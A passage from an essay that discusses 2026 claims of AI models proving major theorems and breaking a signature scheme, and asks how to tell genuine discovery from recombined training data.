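The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and two independent groups confirmed it within a day. Lean's checker has versions in several programming languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Claude's account in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to release it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the result, said mathematicians knew the proof was correct without knowing what it was.

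This leaves open whether a model can form new ideas or only recombine human ones, as the strongest version of the provenance hypothesis holds. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Of the two, only a new type of mathematics would contradict the provenance hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that the quasi-Riemann proof uses many things "that people had toyed with", whereas the Riemann proof seemed at first glance to have "completely different ingredients". His Oxford colleague James Maynard thought it too early to say how much of the Riemann proof was conceptually new.

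The problem may not even have been beyond people. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft of a different proof without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. He says the draft still has problems and is far from ready.

### An attack on a signature scheme

A case from cryptography has more immediate consequences. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) discusses two results from Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, that the company published in July. One is an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages, and the other is an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher.

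By Anthropic's account, the model took 60 hours to develop the HAWK attack with one researcher, at a cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halved the keys' strength in bits, which for a key with 128 bits of strength cuts the work of breaking it from 2^128 steps to 2^64. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had spent two years looking for weaknesses of this kind. A published attack would have ended its candidacy, so it is very unlikely that the model found one in its training text.

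### Tracing where an answer came from

Whenever a model appears to solve an open problem, its answer should be checked against existing papers. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Live in the Future reports that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, showed within days that the model had only found solutions in existing papers. Seven months later, an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart, and Bloom signed a companion paper supporting the result.

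Famous problems are therefore better evidence than obscure ones. If a journal had already published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians would almost certainly have noticed. But OpenAI released 706 results at once in October, and someone would need to search the literature to check whether each of the less famous ones was already known.

Unpublished work is harder to rule out. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on a rival proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins circulated among mathematicians before the announcement, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. In November, Alpöge and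 Buckmaster posted a stronger result, in which the equations break down with no outside force acting on the fluid.

Comparing the finished proofs would not settle such a dispute, because everyone in the field starts from the same earlier work. Quanta Magazine describes how Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder in 2013 and found a scenario in which the equations for a fluid without friction might break down. Two groups that know this work could easily arrive at similar arguments. Dated drafts, records of the model's attempts and a list of all the text it was given would be much better evidence, but the company holds all of these. Likewise, a discovery can be formally defined as a true statement that is absent from the training data, but nobody outside a laboratory can apply this definition to a model whose training data is secret.

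Conversely, a model can produce something its developers apparently did not ask for. On 24 November, OpenAI published a long preprint on how fast computers can multiply matrices. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams noticed that one of the preprint's intermediate steps would answer an early-1970s question about whether a circuit that checks a list for duplicates must grow faster than the list itself. OpenAI had not mentioned this, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone there had noticed. The Lean version does not fully cover that step, so for now the claim rests mainly on the two researchers' reading. If they are right, no person guided the model to this result.

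The refutations of the exponential time hypothesis also disprove a separate conjecture about a variant of 3-SAT, though neither company's paper mentions this. Just as Swanson found an unnoticed treatment in articles by people, researchers can now find unnoticed theorems in articles by models. Future models will probably train on these articles too, which will make it harder to tell what they learned from people.

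### Work that no program can check

Most work lacks the reliable checks available in mathematics and cryptography. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, argues that language models generalize poorly and perform unevenly even in programming. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he thinks this is because existing data barely covers most of the skills that matter economically. He expects laboratories to spend more than $100 billion on collecting training data.

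Part of Ho's argument implies that the source of the data matters more than its amount, although the argument sounds like the data-quantity hypothesis. He says that even when a record shows a person doing a job well, it is hard to tell how the alternatives would have turned out. Suppose a company's files contain a thousand cases in which a manager offered a customer a 10 per cent discount and the customer stayed. The files don't show how many would have stayed at full price, and another thousand such cases wouldn't either. The company could find out by running an experiment in which some customers got no discount.

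Ho's main figure comes from bioinformatics, where GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in only about 30 per cent of complex scientific analyses. He worked on bioinformatics at OpenAI and his first products include data sets for it, so he has a commercial interest in his explanation. The score is compatible with all three hypotheses. To test his explanation, a laboratory could train one copy of a model on several thousand more expert analyses and give another copy the same amount of extra training without them. If only the first copy improved, that would support his explanation.

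Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the newest models are becoming more specialized, improving at programming and advanced mathematics while their writing and simple logic stagnate or get worse. He argues that early models had broad abilities because they were trained on broad text, and that reinforcement learning has since favoured fields with clear rewards. He is only about 40 per cent confident in this.

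The mathematical results don't count against Hunt, since he expected mathematics to keep improving. In a fair test, successive models would do the same tasks in both kinds of field, and people would grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose an older model scores 60 in programming and 50 in writing legal letters, and a newer one scores 90 in programming. If the newer model scored 40 for its letters, that would support Hunt's claim that some skills are getting worse. If it scored 50, missing data would explain the result just as well. If it scored 65 without new data on letters, the gains from programming would seem to have carried over, which would be hard to reconcile with either Hunt's view or Ho's.

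Published experiments come close to this test but don't quite provide it. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning narrowed the range of problems a model could solve within subjects such as mathematics, not that the model lost skill in one subject as it improved in another. Yin and colleagues found that practice on ordinary chat requests improved a small model's mathematics, so skill can carry over from work without a checker to work with one, but Hunt's claim concerns the opposite direction.

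The trend is much clearer in mathematics. According to Understanding AI, the Riemann proof came exactly six months after the unit distance result, which was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. A panel of people with strong forecasting records had put the chance of AI or anyone else solving another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year at only 10 per cent. Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

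People disagree about how far this progress will spread. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can conclusively test, including AI research. Both could be right, because people can't conclusively test whether a wedding plan is good.

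### Why the successes don't identify their cause

Suppose a laboratory's new system proves a theorem that last year's could not. Between the two systems, the laboratory changed the amount of text, its sources, the rewards, the computing power for training and the length of the search for an answer. Keeping or changing each of these five gives 2^5 = 32 possible systems. The laboratory has built only two of them, one with none of the changes and one with all five, so comparing them can't show which change mattered or whether several were needed together.

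The 3-SAT result illustrates the problem. The model wrote 14 million tokens before it had the algorithm. Last year's model might have found it too with that much output, which would mean that the length of the search made the difference. Or it might have started repeating itself after the first hundred thousand tokens, and only reinforcement learning taught the newer model to keep making progress. A laboratory could find out by letting the base model, last year's system and the new one each write 14 million tokens on the same problem. It could also retrain a model without the papers on tensor networks to see whether the discovery depended on those human ideas, which would be a larger version of the experiment on forgotten algorithms. None of the laboratories has reported such a comparison for these results.

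### Claims that no longer hold

Claude began as a model of human text and has since found an algorithm and proofs that specialists had sought for decades. Whatever made this possible, it refutes the claim that a system built on human text can never find what no person knew, at least for complete systems with rewards and checkers. It does not refute the claim for pretraining alone.

Körber and colleagues' songbird analogy also looks weaker, because these systems used the proofs in human text to go further in the same subject. It is harder to decide whether the systems' reasoning is still comparable in scale to people's, because Körber and colleagues never said how to measure it.

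A strong form of the data-quantity hypothesis also looks doubtful. If models had failed at these problems because there was too little human writing on mathematics, it is hard to see why they solved them within six months, when people wrote comparatively little new mathematics. A laboratory might have bought or scanned older, unused material, but more reward training and longer searches are more likely explanations.

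The record is much less informative about facts that nobody can deduce. Uzunoglu and colleagues distinguish systematic facts, which follow from rules (2.3 is less than 8.7), from arbitrary ones, which a model has to read somewhere (the year a novel came out). The theorems of 2026 are all systematic, and so is the weakness in HAWK, which follows from the scheme's published design. Nobody had to measure anything to find them, but someone has to measure the effect of a new drug on the liver or the depth of the unrecorded lake.
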